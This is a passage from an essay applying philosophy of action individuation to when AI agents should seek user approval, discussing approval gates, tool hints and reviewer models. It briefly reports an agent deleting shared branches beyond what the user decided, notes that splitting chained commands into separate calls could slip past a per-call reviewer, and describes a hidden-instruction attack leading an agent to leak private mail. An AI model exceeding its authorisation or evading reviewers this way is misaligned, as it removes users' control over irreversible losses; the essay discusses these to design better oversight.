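Sending a reply was assumed to be permitted here, so the reason to ask for approval must come from an act higher in the tree. Goldman cites Holly Smith's work on this kind of inheritance in ethics. Uttering a sentence isn't wrong in itself, but it can inherit wrongness from the lie it generates. Frightening away a mosquito with the same breath is on a side branch, so it doesn't inherit that wrongness. By the same reasoning, sending the reply inherits a need for approval from accepting the offer.

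The coarse-grained rule, under which any true description can trigger approval, gives the same verdict. The tree also helps the agent ask the owner the right question. The agent should ask "May I accept the candle offer, which the manager hasn't seen?" so that the owner knows what he has to decide. If it asked only "May I send this reply?", he might answer that he has already allowed replies.

### Acts without limit

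The tree could also include pleasing the supplier, spending part of the month's budget and buying candles on a Tuesday, all of which the agent does by the same reply. The legal philosopher Michael Moore complained that a theory like this makes even the laziest people very busy. Goldman answered that being busy depends on effort and attention, so a person twiddling her thumbs is idle even though, on his theory, she performs many act-tokens.

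Moore had a better objection. John kisses Mary once, tenderly, on the cheek. If his kissing her, his kissing her tenderly and his kissing her on the cheek are three acts, he seems to have kissed her three times. Goldman answered that only one of these is an instance of the type *kissing Mary*. The others are instances of more specific types, so there was one kissing, one tender kissing and one kissing on the cheek. He admitted that this answer fails if different descriptions of Mary also produce different act-types. If Mary is John's wife and Trudy's mother, then John's kissing his wife and his kissing Trudy's mother would be two kissings. To avoid this, Goldman suggested following Kim and identifying acts by the people involved, regardless of how those people are described.

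The theory can also give the smaller count, because the single act that a coarse theorist counts is either the root of a tree of acts or the whole tree. Goldman argued that the law needs both ways of counting. A man who drives drunk, too fast and on the wrong side of the road commits three offences in one piece of driving. Yet a court shouldn't punish someone for both battery and aggravated battery when he threw a single punch. An incident log for agents could likewise record one step and list every rule it broke.

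Löbner treats the tree as a way people categorise a single doing. They extend it only as far as interests them, so nobody needs to write out the whole tree. On this reading, which Goldman moved towards in 1979, the agent did one thing, and people distinguish the many acts when they think about it. This makes the complaint that the view generates too many actions much weaker. A user who cares about money and client confidences needs only the branches that lead to those.

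The criterion can also count too few acts. Someone who points with both hands at once has the same property at the same time, so by Goldman's criterion there is only one act-token of pointing. Goldman suggested specifying how the person performs each act. Pfeifer objects that this adds two acts, pointing with the left hand and pointing with the right, but still leaves only one act of plain pointing. AI agents can run into the same problem. If the software executes two identical calls at the same moment, the supplier may get two orders for 300 candles, though by the criterion there is only one act of ordering them. A log should therefore count calls by their identifiers, however it handles act-types.

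### What "by" connects

A coarse theorist can accept that the by-relation is asymmetric but deny that it relates acts. Norvin Richards pointed out that Gerald Ford was the most powerful American by virtue of being President, but was not President by virtue of being the most powerful American, and nobody concludes from this that there were two men. "By" might likewise relate two descriptions of one act and indicate which one explains the other. Goldman replied that he had never claimed that there were two agents. The proper comparison is with Ford's being President and his being the most powerful American, which do seem to be different states of affairs.

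Pfeifer disputes the asymmetry of "by". He imagines an undercover agent who is driving a car and must get his hand near a hidden button above the window without arousing suspicion. A bystander can explain to a visitor who doesn't know the rules of the road that the driver signalled a turn by raising his arm. The driver's colleagues can say that he raised his arm by signalling a turn, since the signal was his cover. If both remarks are true, the correct use of "by" depends on the interests of the person asking, as explanations generally do. Goldman's defenders could say that the colleagues are talking about a different act, such as moving his hand towards the button, but they would then have to depart from the ordinary use of "by" that the argument relies on.

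Another reading explains "by" sentences without referring to acts. Bennett (1995), in *An Analysis of the 'by'-locution*, proposes that "He broke a promise by coming home late" means that some fact about his behaviour, namely that he came home late, conflicted with a promise. His evidence includes sentences such as "He broke the record by not speaking to anyone for five weeks", which contain no obvious act. An agent can similarly lose the shop a good price by leaving the supplier's message unanswered until Saturday. An approval gate can't protect the owner from that loss, because there is no tool call to hold.

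*By*, a philosophy manuscript that defends Anscombe's thesis, explains the asymmetry through grammar. It builds on Sæbø's analysis, in which "break a law" and "destroy the cargo" don't describe an event on their own. They have an empty place for a method, which the "by" phrase fills. When a ship signals surrender by lowering its flag, one event satisfies both "lower the flag" and "signal surrender by lowering the flag". "Lower the flag by signaling surrender" sounds wrong because "lower the flag" has no such empty place.

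These analyses considerably weaken the argument from "by" because they explain the asymmetry without positing two acts, but Goldman's examples about adverbs remain. Pineda, however, argues in *Synchronous Events in By-Sentences* that reading "by" sentences as reports of two simultaneous acts brings heavy ontological commitments. McCann (1983), in *Individuating Actions*, suggested recognizing both fine-grained and coarser actions.

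Whichever reading is right, checking whether the agent broke a rule requires the same extra information. On Sæbø's analysis, a person breaks a law by driving drunk only if driving drunk is illegal, and that illegality isn't part of the driving. People usually write approval rules with verbs that leave the method unspecified, such as "destroy", "commit us to" or "disclose", while tool names tend to give the method, such as "send", "move" or "label". To connect a tool name to a rule, an agent needs the generating condition.

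### Where mistakes should be most common

An agent always knows the act at the root of the tree, because it writes the call. Whether the call needs approval depends on the acts above the root, which depend on conditions that the call may not mention. If the fine-grained view is right, errors should therefore be most common where neither the tool's name nor its arguments mention the generating condition.

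In the inbox task, this means agents should rarely overlook the need to ask before sending a reply or emptying Trash, because what the calls will do is clear from the tools' names. They are likely to do worse at opening the lawyer's messages, since the name "get message" contains no reference to her to-do list. They are likely to do worst with replies like the one to the candle supplier if someone has already permitted routine mail. The word "yes" in the arguments suggests an acceptance, but the call contains nothing about the manager's absence or the size of the stockroom.

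By the same reasoning, an agent that judges a step by its tool's name will sometimes ask for approval needlessly, because the name can suggest an act that the circumstances don't generate. For example, gogcli's documentation has described its "delete" command for Drive files as moving them to the trash, which the user can easily reverse.

A coarse theorist can make the same predictions, because Anscombe's descriptions also depend on wider circumstances. Goldman's version is easier to test because it identifies the circumstance to vary. An experimenter could give an agent the candle offer twice, changing only whether the manager has seen it. She could then repeat both runs with a required field in the send tool that states whether the manager has seen the offer. If the agent stops making mistakes once the field is added, the hidden condition was the problem. If it still accepts offers that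 the manager hasn't seen, it has the relevant fact but is failing to connect it with the instruction to ask.

The experimenter would also have to record whether the agent could have found out about each condition. The supplier's deadline is in a message the agent has already read, and a single search may turn up the stock records, so an agent that misses those conditions has failed to look. But if only the manager knows whether she has seen the offer, the agent can't find out by searching the mailbox and has to ask a person.

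## Where an action ends and how many approvals it needs

On Anscombe and Davidson's view, whatever follows a tool call is an effect of the agent's action. Irving Thalberg, Judith Jarvis Thomson and other philosophers count some of these effects as parts of the action. On their component view, emitting a call that trashes a message is a small action inside a larger one that also includes the message leaving the inbox.

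In *How Many Theories of Act Individuation Are There?*, Ulatowski (2008) illustrates Thalberg's version with a prime minister who presses a button to launch missiles at an enemy country. Moving his finger consists of his decision, some events in his brain and nerves, and the finger's movement. Destroying the enemy's cities consists of all that plus the button's movement, the launch two hours later, and the explosions two hours after the launch. The two actions overlap but are not identical. As Thalberg put it, the prime minister accomplishes more in destroying the cities but doesn't do anything extra.

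Thomson described this position as a middle ground. On this view, a killing is not a shooting, because the killing includes a death, but a killing, a killing by shooting and a killing with a gun can all be the same action. The view therefore avoids Goldman's result that saying "hello" and saying it loudly are two acts. In *Action individuation*, Maher objects that such views need a principled reason for merging some actions and separating others. Carl Ginet defends one such view, and Maher finds his criteria ad hoc. Listing each action's parts partly supplies such a reason. A killing includes a death, which the shooting lacks, but saying "hello" loudly has no part that saying "hello" lacks.

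### The time of a killing

Suppose Smith shoots Jones on Monday and Jones dies of the wound on Wednesday. When did Smith kill him? In "The Time of a Killing" (1971), Thomson thought that no short answer was fully satisfactory. "On Monday" suggests that Jones died on Monday, and "on Wednesday" suggests that Smith did something to him on Wednesday. The gap can also last decades. John Hinckley shot James Brady, the White House press secretary, in 1981. Brady died in 2014, and a medical examiner ruled his death a homicide.

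Suppose Smith shoots Jones on Monday and Jones dies on Wednesday. On the coarse-grained view, the killing is the shooting, so Smith kills Jones two days before Jones dies. This sounds absurd, but defenders reply that it is true but misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with "a man married his widow", which is true although the woman was not yet a widow at the wedding.

On the component view, the killing lasts longer, from Monday to Wednesday, so Smith hasn't killed Jones until Jones dies. But if Smith himself dies on Tuesday, he goes on killing Jones after his own death. Philosophers call this the problem of the acting dead. Ulatowski adds that if the prime minister plays golf while the missiles are in the air, his putting becomes part of his destroying the cities. That objection seems mistaken, since the putt does nothing to cause the explosions and so isn't one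 of the components, but the problem of the acting dead is harder to answer.

Fine-grained theorists have usually favoured the longer span too, but Goldman argued in 1994 that their theory doesn't require it. A killing is roughly a causing of death, and he found it plausible that the causing takes place when Smith pulls the trigger. The killing would then happen at the same time as the finger movement but be distinct from it. He admitted the matter was rather indeterminate and suspected that grammar influences people's answers. "Smith's killing Jones" draws attention to the time and place of Smith's movement, while "Jones's being killed by Smith" draws it to Jones.

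Bennett (1973), in *Shooting, Killing, and Dying*, proposed that Smith performed one action, a shooting on Monday that became a killing on Wednesday. An action can acquire a characteristic after it is over, just as a man can become notorious after his death. Richard Wagner's mother gave birth to the composer of *Parsifal* in 1813, but nobody could have described the birth that way until he had written the opera. Bennett pointed out that prosecutors likewise charge an attacker with assault and change the charge to homicide if the victim dies, because the attack has become a homicide.

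Bennett's proposal explains why it would be false to say on Tuesday that Smith has killed Jones, even though Smith has nothing left to do. It helps less after Jones has died. By Thursday the action counts as a killing, and it took place on Monday, so the awkward claim that Smith killed Jones before Jones died seems true again. Bennett accepted that "on Monday" can be the right answer for someone who already knows about the killing and asks only when that action occurred. A critic can also say that the shooting was a cause of the death all along and that people only found this out on Wednesday.

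*Events, Processes, and the Time of a Killing* rejects the assumption that the killing must be a single event. Someone who bakes a cake mixes the ingredients and puts the tin in the oven, and the baking then continues for another forty minutes without him. Similarly, a killing is a process that starts with the killer's action and continues without him. On this account, Smith was killing Jones before Jones died, but had not yet killed him. According to the paper, "was killing" sounds strange if Smith fired one shot and went home because most killings are quick.

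Courts date a killing differently for different purposes, according to the legal philosopher Michael Moore, whose findings Goldman reports. A murder conviction requires the intent to kill to coincide with the act, and in applying that requirement courts date the killing to the killer's movement. When they apply the time limit on bringing a prosecution, they date it to the victim's death.

### Thirty days in Trash

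Deleted mail raises the same problem. Suppose an agent moves a client's message to Trash on 1 March, nobody restores it, and Gmail purges it on 31 March. Whether or not the message counted as deleted on 1 March, we can ask when the agent destroyed it. Davidson would have to say 1 March. On the component view, the agent's act of destroying it lasted the whole month. For Bennett, the agent did something on 1 March that became a destruction on 31 March.

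If the lawyer finds the message on 12 March and restores it, the agent never destroyed it. All the theories can accept this, but the process account most naturally describes the interval before the message was restored. On that account, the message was being lost until the lawyer stopped the process, just as someone can be building a house that never gets built because the money runs out.

An approval gate can prevent the loss only on 1 March, because the agent makes no further call after that and Gmail's software removes the message on schedule. Shutting the agent down on 2 March would not save the message, just as Smith's death on Tuesday doesn't save Jones. A reviewer who waits until the loss is moments away will have no call left to block.

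Bennett allowed that "Smith is killing Jones" can be literally true while Smith is shooting if the death is both certain and very close. A purge is a month away, and anyone who looks in Trash can prevent it. How likely it is to happen depends on the user. The shop owner would probably spot a mistake in time, so he can regard the move as unfinished. The lawyer might not, so for her the loss is more likely from the first day.

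The agent's log should also account for the delay between moving an item to Trash and permanently deleting it. The entry "Moved to Trash" is accurate on 1 March but incomplete by April, when the item has been permanently deleted. If the entry also gives the purge date, the user can see how long she has to restore the item.

### A rule that doesn't depend on the theory

An agent can know when to ask for approval without settling these disagreements if it follows one common form of rule. The rule is "Ask before a step if the step is, or would bring about, an act of type F", where F might be destroying a message. A step brings about an act of type F if the agent would do F by taking the step.

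1. The three views can agree on the facts about a proposed call: what it would change, in which circumstances, and what would follow.
2. They can also agree on whether the agent would destroy a message by emitting the call. They differ over what makes a sentence of this kind true.
3. Suppose the sentence is true. On the coarse-grained view, emitting the call is destroying the message, so the step is an act of type F. On the fine-grained view, the step generates a separate act of type F. On the component view, the step is the part of a larger act of type F that brings about the rest. The agent has to ask in each case.
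4. Suppose the sentence is false. Then the step neither is nor brings about an act of type F on any of the views, and this rule gives the agent no reason to ask.

The rule has to cover any step that "is" or "would bring about" an act of type F. If it covered only steps that are acts of type F, an agent that took the fine-grained view literally would never ask for approval, because on that view emitting a call is never the same act as destroying a message. The rule also has to cover planned series of steps, since an agent can clear an inbox through a series of calls, none of which clears it alone.

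Ginet held that no other significant question in the philosophy of action depends on how people individuate actions, and that the dispute is merely verbal. He seems to be right about rules of this form, but the theories give different results when an instruction mentions the number of actions, the completion of an action, or permission for "that action". The table applies the theories to a single call that moves a message to Trash, from which Gmail later purges it.

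| View | How many actions | When the destroying is complete | What permission for "that action" attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | One, with several descriptions | When the agent has emitted the call | The step, whatever else it turns out to be |
| Fine-grained | One for each act-type, including trashing and destroying | At the call, on the answer Goldman found plausible; at the purge, on the more usual one | One act, so permission to trash is not permission to destroy |
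| Component | A small action inside one or more larger ones | At the purge | However much of the sequence the user meant |

An agent can't follow the instruction "check with me after every ten actions" until someone chooses a unit, such as tool calls or messages. "Tell me when you've finished deleting" is similarly unclear about when the deletion ends, so the agent could report on 1 March or on 31 March.

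### How courts and insurers count

US courts have to determine the number of actions, because the Constitution forbids putting anyone in jeopardy twice for the same offence. They do this by deciding on a unit of prosecution, the amount of conduct that makes up one offence under a statute.

In *Blockburger v. United States* (1932), a man had sold morphine to the same buyer on two successive days. The Supreme Court counted two sales because the buyer had made a new bargain by paying for more after the first delivery. It also upheld two convictions for the second sale alone, one for not selling from the original stamped package and one for selling without a written order. The Court held that two provisions define separate offences if each requires proof of a fact that the other does not.

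The defendant in *Bell v. United States* (1955) had transported two women across a state line on one trip, in breach of a federal law against transporting women for prostitution. Congress had not made clear whether each woman or each trip counted as an offence, so the Court resolved the doubt in the defendant's favour and counted one. Both here and in the case where one sale made two offences, the Court based the number on what the statutes prohibited rather than on how many actions the defendant had performed.

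This approach also helps with a puzzle that Pfeifer quotes from the philosopher Monroe Beardsley. A woman who had shot her boyfriend outside a New Jersey bar received ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon and another seven for possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley asked how the last two could be distinct crimes with separate punishments unless they were distinct actions. The *Blockburger* test gives an answer without counting actions. Possession with intent requires proof of an intent, but everything required to prove simple possession is also required to prove possession with intent, so the two charges are one offence under the test.

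Moore defended the coarse-grained view in *Act and Crime* (1993). His hardest case is a man who kills two people, Jones and Long, with one shot. The man did more wrong than if he had killed only Jones, yet on Moore's view he performed one act. Moore therefore distinguished act-types by their victims, so that the one act is of two wrongful types, killing Jones and killing Long. Goldman objected that this leaves out the obvious fact that the man committed two offences of killing, and argued that the fine-grained view easily accounts for it.

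Goldman's advantage here is smaller than he suggests. By his own criterion, the shot produces only one act of plain killing, just as pointing with both hands is only one act of pointing. He can get two acts only by treating killing Jones and killing Long as different properties, which means he has to count victims, as Moore does.

Courts also group offences. In a Pennsylvania case that Goldman discusses, the court barred multiple punishments for offences arising from a single "act, transaction, or episode". He inferred that the judges added "transaction" and "episode" because they felt "act" alone might cover too little. They may just have wanted to be thorough, but the phrase shows that "act" alone didn't define the unit they needed.

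An insurance dispute shows how much money can depend on whether events are counted as one or two. The leaseholder of the World Trade Center had insured the complex for roughly $3.5 billion per "occurrence" when hijackers flew two airliners into it on 11 September 2001, about a quarter of an hour apart. He argued that the attacks were two occurrences, and the insurers argued that they were one. The final policy wording was unsettled at the time, so the courts first had to decide which draft form bound each insurer. One form defined an occurrence as all losses from one cause or "one series of similar causes", and a federal appeals court held in 2003 that the attacks were a single occurrence under that definition. Another form didn't define the term, and in 2004 a jury found two occurrences for nine insurers that had relied on that form.

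The attacks that morning therefore counted as one occurrence for some insurers and two for others. The difference came from the contracts rather than from any further fact about the attacks. Similarly, a user and an agent can agree in advance on what counts as one action, or they can argue about it after a loss.

### How ordinary people count

An agent without a definition of an action might try to count actions as its user would. Ulatowski tested how people count by giving 75 philosophy students each one of two stories based on Anscombe's pump example. In both, Smith's job is to pump water to a house. When someone tells him that the supply now contains a substance, he replies that he doesn't care and just wants to earn his pay. The substance is a poison that kills the people in the house in one story, and an antibiotic that cures them of a severe infection in the other.

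Of the students who read about the poison, 61 per cent said that operating the pump and poisoning the inhabitants were the same thing. Of those who read about the antibiotic, 87 per cent said that operating the pump and saving the inhabitants were distinct. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Ulatowski (2012) concluded that it seems mistaken to assume that one account of how to tell actions apart fits every case. The abstract of Ulatowski's later book, reproduced in *Call* (Bauer, 2026), generalises the result, saying that people attach bad consequences to the act that caused them and keep good ones separate.

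The experiment is good evidence that neither the coarse-grained view nor the fine-grained view is simply common sense. It is weaker evidence about what people believe actions are, because it used only one pair of stories, and students who answered "the same thing" may have meant that Smith couldn't excuse himself by saying he was only pumping water. In his dissertation, Ulatowski also took the results as partial support for the coarse-grained view, which is hard to reconcile with the 87 per cent.

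If people judge AI agents in the same way, a user will probably reject the description "I only moved the file" if the move destroyed something, but may accept it if the move helped her. The number of actions she counts would then depend on the outcome. An agent doesn't know the outcome when it decides whether to ask, so it can't use her ordinary sense of "one action" to work out how many approvals it needs.

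### Counting by what licenses an action

Maher proposes to distinguish actions by their role among norms, meaning what licenses them and what they license in turn, whereas the usual theories distinguish them by when they occur and what they cause. In his main example, a baseball player, Martin, hits a pitch. Only the player whose turn it is to bat can make a hit, so a fan who ran onto the field and struck the ball would not have made one. The hit also changes what people may and should do. Martin should now run to first base, and the fielders should try to get him out. These changes hold even if Martin collapses on the spot and nobody chases the ball.

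Accepting the candle supplier's offer fits this pattern well, because the shop's rule requires the manager to see the offer first and the acceptance entitles the supplier to expect payment. Deleting a message fits less well, because an agent can delete one just as thoroughly without permission. If permission were part of what made something a deletion, unauthorised deletions would be impossible. Maher's treatment of ordinary actions avoids this result by relying on responsibility. For example, turning on a light is the particular thing for which someone can ask the person's reasons, or criticise her.

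The proposal is contestable as a general theory of what actions are, but it is more useful than its rivals for counting approvals because it focuses on who can authorize a step. Suppose the owner has to approve any purchase over a certain amount, the manager has to see every offer, and the candle order falls under both rules. Sending the reply is one tool call, and a coarse theorist would call it one action, but it still needs clearance from both people because neither can give it on the other's behalf.

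### Batches and chains of commands

A single command can also affect many things. An agent sorting the shop owner's mailbox might delete 200 messages with one "batch delete". A coarse theorist counts this as one action, while a fine-grained theorist can count at least 201, the deletion of the batch plus the deletion of each message in it. Neither count is a sensible number of questions to ask the owner, because hundreds of prompts would wear him out and a single prompt reading "Run this command?" would hide the size of the loss.

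A better unit is the decision the user has to make. If all 200 messages are newsletters from shops he no longer uses, he has one decision to make, and one question is enough if it gives the number of messages and describes them. If 190 are newsletters and ten are invoices, he may want to keep the invoices, so the agent should let him answer separately for each group. The number of things affected matters even when there is only one movement, as in the case of the single shot. If the agent finishes the newsletters and then decides to clear out old receipts too, it should ask again, because a new decision counts separately, as in *Blockburger*.

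The rules for deployed agents in 2026 deal with two risks of miscounting actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a reviewer approves or blocks a coding agent's steps. If the agent joins several commands with "&&", which runs each command only if the one before it succeeded, the reviewer treats the whole chain as one action. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the reviewer judges the program.

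Chained commands need to be judged as a unit because the effect of one can depend on another. For example, a chain might move into a folder and then delete everything in the current folder. The first command is harmless alone, and the second doesn't specify which files it will delete, so only the whole chain shows what will be lost. In Goldman's terms, the first command supplies the generating condition for the loss. Judging the chain as a unit also prevents an agent from hiding a dangerous command behind a harmless one.

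Reviewing a chain as one action doesn't mean that permission for one part covers the rest. According to Anthropic, the request "clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch delete. (Branches are parallel versions of a code project.) In an incident from the company's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and deleted them with a single command. The user may have meant only the copies on her own machine, and she had never decided to delete the branches the agent selected.

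An agent could avoid the rule about chains, even by accident, by issuing its commands as separate calls. Each call would look harmless to a reviewer that checked it in isolation. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls, so it can in principle detect that the latest deletion is the 150th.

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents click and type on a screen, recommends grouping risky actions into one confirmation if they are imminent and well defined, but leaving out future steps that are still unclear. The agent should do as much safe work as it can before asking, then explain the risk and how it will make the change.

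Both conditions make sense if an approval is a decision about particular results. "Delete these 200 messages" is well defined once the agent has run the search and can show the owner what it found, but "Delete whatever looks old" is not, because it leaves the agent to make most of the decisions after he has answered. The action also has to be imminent because the mailbox can change. If the owner approves a deletion on Monday and the agent carries it out on Wednesday, the same search may return messages that arrived in between, which he has made no decision about.

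The guide also shows why neither clicks nor calls are a reliable unit. OpenAI's model can return several clicks and keystrokes in one call, and the developer's software runs them all in order before taking the next screenshot. Suppose one call selects all the messages on the screen, clicks "Delete" and then clicks "OK" in the warning. A gate that checks only between calls must stop this before the first click, because the messages will be gone by the next screenshot. Asking about every click would interrupt the owner three times for one decision. The agent should ask once, after it has identified the messages and before it sends the clicks that delete them.

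## Which effects make a step an action in the user's sense

The rule "ask before a step that is, or would bring about, an act of type F" gives the same answers on every theory of action individuation, but someone has to specify F. A user who says "ask before deleting" has done so. If the user says only "ask before acting", the theories can't be used to specify F, because on all of them far more steps count as actions than the user has in mind.

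### Why the instruction can't mean what it literally says

A search is an action by Davidson's criterion, because the agent set out to search the mailbox. Goldman and Thomson would agree, though they differ from Davidson over how many actions the search involves. If "acting" had this sense in "ask before acting", an agent sorting a mailbox would have to ask before its first search and again before it opened each message. No agent could comply, because writing a question to the user is also an action, so the agent would have to ask before asking.

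The user also said "Sort my mailbox", so she expects the agent to make progress without her and must mean only some of its steps. Ordinary speech often narrows "act" and "do" like this. Someone who stands watching a kitchen fire is doing something, but a person who shouts "Do something!" at him isn't mistaken, because she means that he should do something about the fire.

What the user contrasts with acting can be a clue to the narrower class. Yue asked her agent to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and not to "action" until told, so she was contrasting action with looking and suggesting. Her purpose is another clue, because people who ask to be consulted usually want a chance to stop a result they would regret.

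The two clues can conflict. Opening a message counts as looking, so by her contrast between looking and acting it needs no approval. But opening the lawyer's messages marks them as read, which takes them off her to-do list, the kind of result she wanted to prevent. Her purpose is the better guide here, because she probably chose the word "acting" without thinking about this effect.

Some users want to approve everything, for example while trying out a new agent. "Show me every command before you run it" is a better way to request this than "ask before acting", and software can easily enforce it because tool calls are easy to identify.

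### Four candidate boundaries

A developer turning the instruction into a rule could define an action by any one of four effects: the step changes stored data, reaches someone or something outside the user's environment, is hard to undo, or makes a statement or commitment on the user's behalf. The table applies each definition to the inbox task, alongside the answers the lawyer and the shop owner would give.

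| Step | Changes stored data | Reaches outside | Hard to undo | Speaks for the user | Lawyer wants to be asked | Shop owner wants to be asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Open a message | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Save a draft reply | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Apply a label | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Archive a message | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
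| Move a message to Trash | Yes | No | Not for 30 days | No | Yes | No |
| Send a reply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empty Trash | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

If the agent asked before every step that would change stored data, it would catch every step that either user wants to approve, but it would also ask needless questions. The lawyer would have to approve labels and drafts, and the shop owner would have to approve labels and nearly everything the agent does with his newsletters.

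This boundary also misses harm that doesn't change stored data. If the agent looks up a client's name and case number on a public website, nothing in the lawyer's files changes, but the website's operator now has both. The boundary also treats sending a reply as no more serious than saving a draft, since each adds one item to the mailbox. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) avoided this in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, where they sorted the tools in a simulated office they built for training small models into those that only compute, those that read, those that write something correctable, and those that are destructive. They put sending mail in the destructive group, with deleting events, because the recipients have read the message even though "the mailbox only gains a message".

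A rule that counts any outside contact as an action covers the sent reply and the website lookup, but it misses emptying Trash, which nobody outside notices. It's also unclear where "outside" begins. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, notes that "external" might mean beyond a company's network or beyond the user's own machine. The rule is hard to apply to the shop owner's drafts too, because saving one involves nobody outside the account, but his partner may then send it to a customer.

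Difficulty of undoing fits the shop owner best, since drafts are the only step it gets wrong for him. It fits the lawyer less well, because she can unarchive a message with one click, but only if she notices that it's gone. And if the agent has opened forty messages, the "mark as unread" button helps only if someone recorded which forty they were. This test also counts steps that few people would want to approve, such as sending "Thanks, received", because they can't be undone.

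Whether someone can undo a step may also depend on what other people do in the meantime. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) describe a failure they call phantom compensation, in which a company withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it. Suppose the agent accepts the candle offer and retracts the acceptance an hour later. The shop no longer owes anything, but the supplier may have turned another buyer away.

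The boundary at speaking or committing explains why so many advisers single out sending mail for approval. It classifies the steps in the table the same way as the boundary at outside contact, but the two can differ. A web search reaches outside without speaking for anyone. If the agent writes in the shop's own order book that the owner has approved the candles, it speaks for him although nothing leaves the shop. Emptying Trash is again the counterexample, because it communicates nothing to anyone but can destroy ten years of correspondence.

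How well a boundary works depends heavily on the user. The stored-data boundary matches the lawyer's answers on six of the eight steps and the shop owner's on four. Difficulty of undoing matches the lawyer's on five and the owner's on seven. Both users are imaginary, so the scores only illustrate the problem. Combining the boundaries doesn't solve it, because an agent that asks whenever any of the four applies would ask the same questions on these eight steps as one using the stored-data boundary alone, including the needless ones.

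The four effects therefore work better as warning signs than as definitions of "action". Each is a common reason people regret a step, but which ones count for a particular user depends on what she is trying to protect.

### Hints attached to tools

In the Model Context Protocol, a server offers tools such as "send message", and the application that runs the agent, called the host, forwards the model's calls to the server. Since March 2025, server developers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool.

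| Hint | What it declares | Value if the author sets nothing | What a host might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool doesn't modify its environment | No | Skip the confirmation |
| Destructive | Its changes may be more than additions | Yes | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No | Retry safely after a failure |
| Open-world | It deals with outside entities | Yes | Treat what comes back with suspicion |

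The read-only hint corresponds roughly to the inbox table's boundary for stored data, the open-world hint to outside contact, and the destructive hint to difficulty of undoing. None of the three corresponds to speaking for the user. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotations implements JsonSerializable*, a reference page for programmers, defines a non-destructive tool as one that makes "only additive updates". A mail server's developer could therefore mark "send message" as non-destructive in good faith, since sending a message removes nothing. A host that asked for approval only for destructive tools would then let the agent accept the candle offer without asking the user.

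A host that follows the cautious defaults treats a tool without hints as destructive and open to the world. But a host can't rely on the hints that authors set, because a tool declared read-only can still delete files. When developers first discussed the proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how an application could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". The developers decided to call every such flag a hint and to tell hosts to distrust hints from servers they have no reason to trust.

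Even an accurate hint describes one tool in isolation. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a tool that searches email, which is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. If the agent can also send data out, a malicious instruction hidden in one message could lead it to search for private mail and pass it on.

Many tool authors set no hints. Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools from servers in the protocol's official registry in July 2026 and found that 26.0 per cent had none. A single publisher supplied 45 per cent of those tools and filled in all four hints on every one. Among the rest, 47.2 per cent had no hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found none on 58.8 per cent of 2,766 tools from a random sample of servers. Authors who set the destructive hint often did so on tools they had also declared read-only, where the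 hint has no meaning. Only 12.9 per cent of the tools in the larger collection had a destructive hint that applied.

Few hosts act on the hints. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how 41 popular open-source hosts and developer toolkits handle an ordinary tool call by default. Thirty-two run it without any approval step, seven ask the user first, and one, Qwen Code, leaves the decision to a model. Only Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, decides from the hints. It asks unless the tool's author has marked the tool as non-destructive and also as either read-only or closed to the outside world. Marking a tool as destructive made no difference in any host except Codex CLI and Qwen Code.

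Yao and colleagues also estimated what would happen if every host asked for approval before running any tool whose author had not marked it read-only or non-destructive. They paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 of the applications. In 60.7 per cent of these pairs, the tool runs without approval by default, and the change would cut that to 5.4 per cent. But for tools that had looked risky and turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the user is asked needlessly would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 per cent. These figures count combinations of software, not how often people use them, but they show the same trade-off as the stored-data boundary.

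The study's labels depended on a judgement about what "destructive" means. Two language models labelled the tools, and two people checked a sample. In every disagreement over whether a tool was destructive, the models had labelled it destructive but the people considered its effect reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

### A judge for the doubtful cases

Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI replaces a fixed label with a judgement where a label would be unreliable. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe how its developers assign each kind of action to one of three groups. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the system asks the user. Scrolling a page never is, so the system goes ahead. Clicking a button may or may not be, because the button could open a menu or place an order. For these doubtful cases, a language model reads the proposed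 action and the history of the task and answers four questions:

- Could the action have real-world consequences for the user's safety or security?
- Could it cause irreversible changes, or changes that take complex steps to undo?
- Does it affect the integrity of data, privacy or the state of the system in a significant way?
- Could it affect other users or outside entities in any impactful way?

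If the answer to any question is yes, the user must approve the action, and the model should answer yes when it is unsure. The questions cover three of the four boundaries, and the prompt's examples cover the fourth by requiring approval for a click that sends an email or makes a purchase.

This arrangement addresses the main weakness of judging by a tool's name, because the judge can consider what the button does on this particular page. But the judge has only the context it is given, so it would have no reason to treat opening the lawyer's messages as significant unless something in the history mentioned her to-do list. Careful readers could also disagree about whether creating an ordinary new file needs approval, because the prompt's examples require approval for code that creates files "that were not approved" but not for harmless code that creates or opens files.

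### Three levels of confirmation

The guide in which OpenAI recommends grouping imminent risky actions also lists types of action by how much approval each one needs. OpenAI distinguishes three levels:

- **The user must take over.** Only the user should take the last step in changing a password, or bypass a browser's safety warning or a paywall.
- **The agent must ask at the time.** This covers deleting data, changing who has access to something, installing newly downloaded software, financial transactions, medical-care actions, and sending or submitting anything that represents the user to someone else.
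- **Permission in the original request is enough.** This covers logging in to a site the user asked to visit, uploading files, and moving or renaming them. If the request leaves the permission unclear, the agent should ask just before the step.

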